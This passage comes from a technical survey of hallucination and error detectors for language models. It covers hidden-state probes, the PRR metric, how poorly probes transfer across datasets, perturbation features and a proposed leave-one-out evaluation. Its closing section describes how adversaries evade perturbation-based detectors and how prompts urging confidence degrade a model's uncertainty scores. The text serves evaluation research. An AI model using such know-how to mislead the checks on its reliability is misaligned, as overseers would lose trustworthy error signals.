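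A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues passed each answer through a second language model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 80.7% to 86.4%, but running the second model takes extra compute.

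Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that a significant share of such errors have high probability and low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) identifies them by checking that the model consistently answers a direct question correctly, then testing whether a prompt with the same meaning leads to a false answer. Rewording the question might expose this kind of error even when repeated sampling doesn't, but both methods could fail to detect an error caused by missing knowledge.

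Tan and colleagues did not perturb activations, so their results don't show how many repeated errors would remain after noise injection or a step along the gradient. An answer that stays the same across sampled outputs can still change when the model's hidden states change. But some of these errors may lie far from any decision boundary, as the lorry mistaken for a ship did.

### When the ranking breaks down

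Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 static probes to find out how well they rank answers from unfamiliar datasets. Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, the tester rejects the least confident answers one after another, records the average quality of the remaining answers, and takes the area $A$ under the resulting curve. The ratio compares this area with those of a random and a perfect ranking:

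$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, a random one has 0, and a negative value means the ranking is worse than random. For answers that are either right or wrong, PRR is a rescaled AURC. The four answers that illustrated AURC at the start had an average risk of 0.333, compared with 0.208 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Their PRR is therefore $(0.5-0.333)/(0.5-0.208) = 0.57$.

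Stacey and colleagues trained each probe on 1,800 examples. They tested the probes on three datasets with short answers (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) and three with long ones (PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and two collections of news articles to summarise). They graded the answers with AlignScore, a trained measure of how well a text agrees with a reference. The table shows the average PRR on Llama-3.1-8B for SAPLMA probes that use either a middle layer or the last one.

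| Training data for the probe | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long answers, middle layer | Long answers, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Several other datasets, from both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
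| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Leaving the test dataset out of training reduced the middle-layer probe's PRR from 0.63 to 0.46 on short answers and from 0.32 to 0.03 on long ones. The probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, had a PRR of 0.57 on short answers and −0.01 on long ones. On short answers, the probe was therefore better than this baseline only when it had trained on the same dataset, and on a second model, Gemma-2-9B, it was never better.

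Variety in the training data seems to matter more than similarity of task. On short answers, middle-layer probes trained on several datasets from a different task did better than probes trained on one dataset from the same task (0.35 against 0.26 on Llama, and 0.30 against 0.11 on Gemma).

The size of the drop also depends on the grader. When a language model instead of AlignScore graded the test answers, the middle-layer probe's PRR on Llama fell less, from 0.68 to 0.55 on short answers and from 0.33 to 0.14 on long ones. The two graders evidently score long answers by different criteria. On PubMedQA, with no change of dataset, a probe trained on the language model's grades and tested with AlignScore had a PRR of −0.08, compared with 0.39 for a probe trained and tested with AlignScore. A developer who changes the grader between training and testing could mistake the resulting drop for an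 effect of distribution shift.

Stacey and colleagues also trained linear probes on each dataset separately and tested them on the same dataset. These probes worked, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness. But the relationship between the states and correctness that a probe learned on one dataset did not hold on another.

Tests on familiar data may not show which detector design will transfer best to a new task. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, a probe that used the mean hidden state of all answer tokens had a PRR of 0.58 on familiar data, and one that used only the last token had 0.57. When the probes were trained on a different task from the one they were tested on, the mean-state probe had a PRR of 0.25 and the last-token probe had 0.09.

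One partial remedy is to trust the probe less on unfamiliar inputs. Stacey and colleagues' Hybrid Back-Off measures how far an input lies from the training data with a Mahalanobis distance, and gives the answer's probability more weight as the distance grows. For Llama's short answers, its PRR was 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 to 0.61 in the other settings. It failed on long answers from unfamiliar datasets because the probability it falls back on is no better than chance there. It also ranks each score against the whole test set, so a developer would have to adapt it to score answers one at a time.

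### Transfer within and across domains

Yang, Wu and colleagues tested transfer with linear probes that read only the question and predict how often the model will answer it correctly. They measured the true rate from 100 sampled answers. The table shows some of the Brier scores for Olmo-3-7B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The last row, added for comparison, shows $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the model's average accuracy on the dataset. Guessing $m$ for every question gives a Brier score no higher than this.

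| Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Constant guess (upper limit) | 0.250 | 0.019 | 0.062 | 0.090 |

Yang, Wu and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently across domains. In the table, every probe trained on facts and tested on mathematics, or the reverse, did worse than a constant guess, as did both probes trained on one factual dataset and tested on the other. A constant guess requires knowing the model's average accuracy on the new dataset, which a developer can estimate from a small labelled sample.

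Differences in accuracy explain much of this pattern. Olmo answered 93% of the GSM8K problems and 90% of the MATH problems correctly, so a probe trained on one predicts about the right success rate on the other. But Olmo answered only 2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and the probe trained on GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.604 on SimpleQA, a typical error of $\sqrt{0.604}$, or 78 percentage points. With accuracy so low, nearly all of that error must be overconfidence. Conversely, the probe trained on SimpleQA greatly underestimated Olmo's accuracy on GSM8K.

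The Brier score can worsen because a probe's scores drift up or down overall or because the probe ranks questions less well, so these results don't show which effect dominated. A probe whose scores are 78 points too high on every question could still rank the questions well. Training on TriviaQA and GSM8K together gave Olmo's probe Brier scores of 0.115 and 0.037 on those two datasets, close to those of the specialised probes, but mixing datasets did not reliably help on general exam questions.

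### From static probes to perturbation features

These results are all for static probes, so they don't establish how well a classifier trained on perturbation features would transfer, but they give two reasons for doubt. First, like a probe, such a classifier learns from labelled answers which patterns indicate an error, and those patterns can change with the data. Second, CCPS takes its features from the final hidden state, and Stacey and colleagues' last-layer probes were usually less robust than their middle-layer ones.

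CCPS may transfer to new topics better than a probe that reads 4,096 activations. Such a probe can learn to recognise the topics on which the model does badly, which doesn't help with new ones. CCPS has only 75 features per token, and a flip distance has the same definition in every dataset. Typical flip distances can still differ between datasets, however. A distance of 8 might indicate a reliable answer to a trivia question but an unreliable one to a mathematics problem.

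Evidence on how well perturbation features transfer across datasets is mixed. CCPS transferred well to MMLU-Pro, but Miao and colleagues' version usually transferred poorly. The test of Lyapunov Probes across datasets did not compare them with an ordinary transferred probe.

In a related study, *Trust in One Round*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of hidden states without perturbing them. They passed GPT-4o's answers through BERT, a much smaller language model, and trained a classifier on 70 features that describe how smoothly BERT's hidden state changes from token to token. When trained and tested on the same kind of data, the classifier had an AUROC of 57.3% on FEVER (general claims to check), 54.3% on WikiBio (biographies) and 46.0% on SciFact (scientific claims).

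Yang, Huang and colleagues then trained it on all three datasets together and tested it on TruthfulQA as well. They report only a marginal drop there and call the signal robust. But a score that starts close to 50% has little left to lose. Their alternative classifier, based on sentence embeddings, shows the opposite problem. It reached 68% on FEVER and WikiBio but only 25.5% on SciFact, where it usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones. (Another table in the paper gives 35.0% for what seems to be the same test.)

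### A direct test of transfer

Only a test on data that the detector has never used can show whether perturbation features transfer better than static ones. Such a test could run as follows:

1. Collect several datasets in each of several domains. For images, also collect several kinds of corruption, each at several strengths.
2. Leave out one dataset. Use the others to fit the classifier and to choose the perturbation size, the temperature and the threshold.
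3. Freeze all of these and score the left-out data once.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the left-out one.
5. Do the same with whole domains, leaving out all the datasets of a domain together.
6. For images, do the same with kinds of corruption. If blur is the one left out, no blurred image of any strength may remain in the training or tuning data.

The controls used in development, the original answer probability and a static probe on a middle layer all go through the same steps. The amount of training data should stay constant, as in Stacey and colleagues' design. Otherwise a detector could do worse simply because leaving out a domain removed half of its training examples.

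Each failure needs its own measurement:

| Failure | What to measure on the left-out data |
|---|---|
| Threshold drift | The shares of correct and wrong answers that the frozen threshold accepts, compared with the shares on familiar data |
| Unfamiliar but correct | The share of correct predictions that the detector rejects, separately for changed and unchanged inputs |
| Stable errors | AUROC using only those wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample |
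| Loss of ranking | AUROC, compared with that of the same detector trained on data like the left-out data |

The comparison in the last row distinguishes a detector that transfers poorly from a dataset that is hard for every detector. After recording the frozen results, the tester can also refit the threshold on labelled examples from the new data. If this restores the original acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, the problem was drift.

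A small drop isn't enough to recommend a detector. Suppose the test gives these hypothetical results:

| Detector | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, left-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| Static probe | 84% | 68% |
| Classifier with perturbation features | 80% | 74% |
| Answer probability | 73% | 73% |

The perturbation features transfer better than the static probe, which a test on familiar data would not have shown. But in the new domain they are only one point better than a score that needs no training, so they may not be worth the extra computation. An average over all left-out domains can hide such cases, so test reports should list the result for each domain.

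Published evaluations are rarely this thorough. Of the papers on probes that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 54% tested only one type of shift, 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training, and no two used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets.

For images, the corruption can also interact with the detector's perturbation, as noise did with Kalita and Singh's blurring test. A detector that does well on one corruption because of this interaction may not do well on others. PRO and the robust radius have no classifier to retrain, but they still need testing on other data because their settings and thresholds come from particular data.

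### Manipulated inputs

Researchers have long used perturbation to detect inputs that adversaries have altered. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a family of detectors that check whether a network's prediction changes when its input or parameters change.

Perturbation can expose many early attacks because they searched for the smallest change that would alter the label, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary. Suppose a photograph lies 2 units from the boundary and an attack moves it 2.01 units towards it, leaving it 0.01 units past the boundary. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 perpendicular to the boundary would change the altered image's label about 49% of the time, but the original photograph's label only about 3 times in 100,000. A detector can therefore treat an input as suspect if noise changes its label unusually often, or if the distance to the nearest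 label change is unusually small.

Closeness to a decision boundary is a property of the attack, and a manipulated image doesn't have to be close to one. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers who don't know that a detector exists from those who know roughly how it works and those who know it completely. They cite an earlier study in which Carlini and colleagues tested ten detectors and showed that attackers could break all of them. Good results against attackers who don't know about a detector are therefore no evidence that it protects against those who do.

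Language models have a similar weakness. Bakman and colleagues measured how the PRR of their 19 scores changed when they altered the prompt. Random typos and earlier turns of a conversation had little effect on most scores, but prompts that encouraged the model to sound confident lowered PRR on several datasets. The drop was largest for scores based on token probabilities with GPT-4o-mini, and smaller for scores that compare several answers. A detector that withstands accidental noise can therefore still be easy to mislead on purpose. The study did not include CCPS, noise injection or any other detector that perturbs hidden states, so a developer who expects manipulation would have to test these separately.
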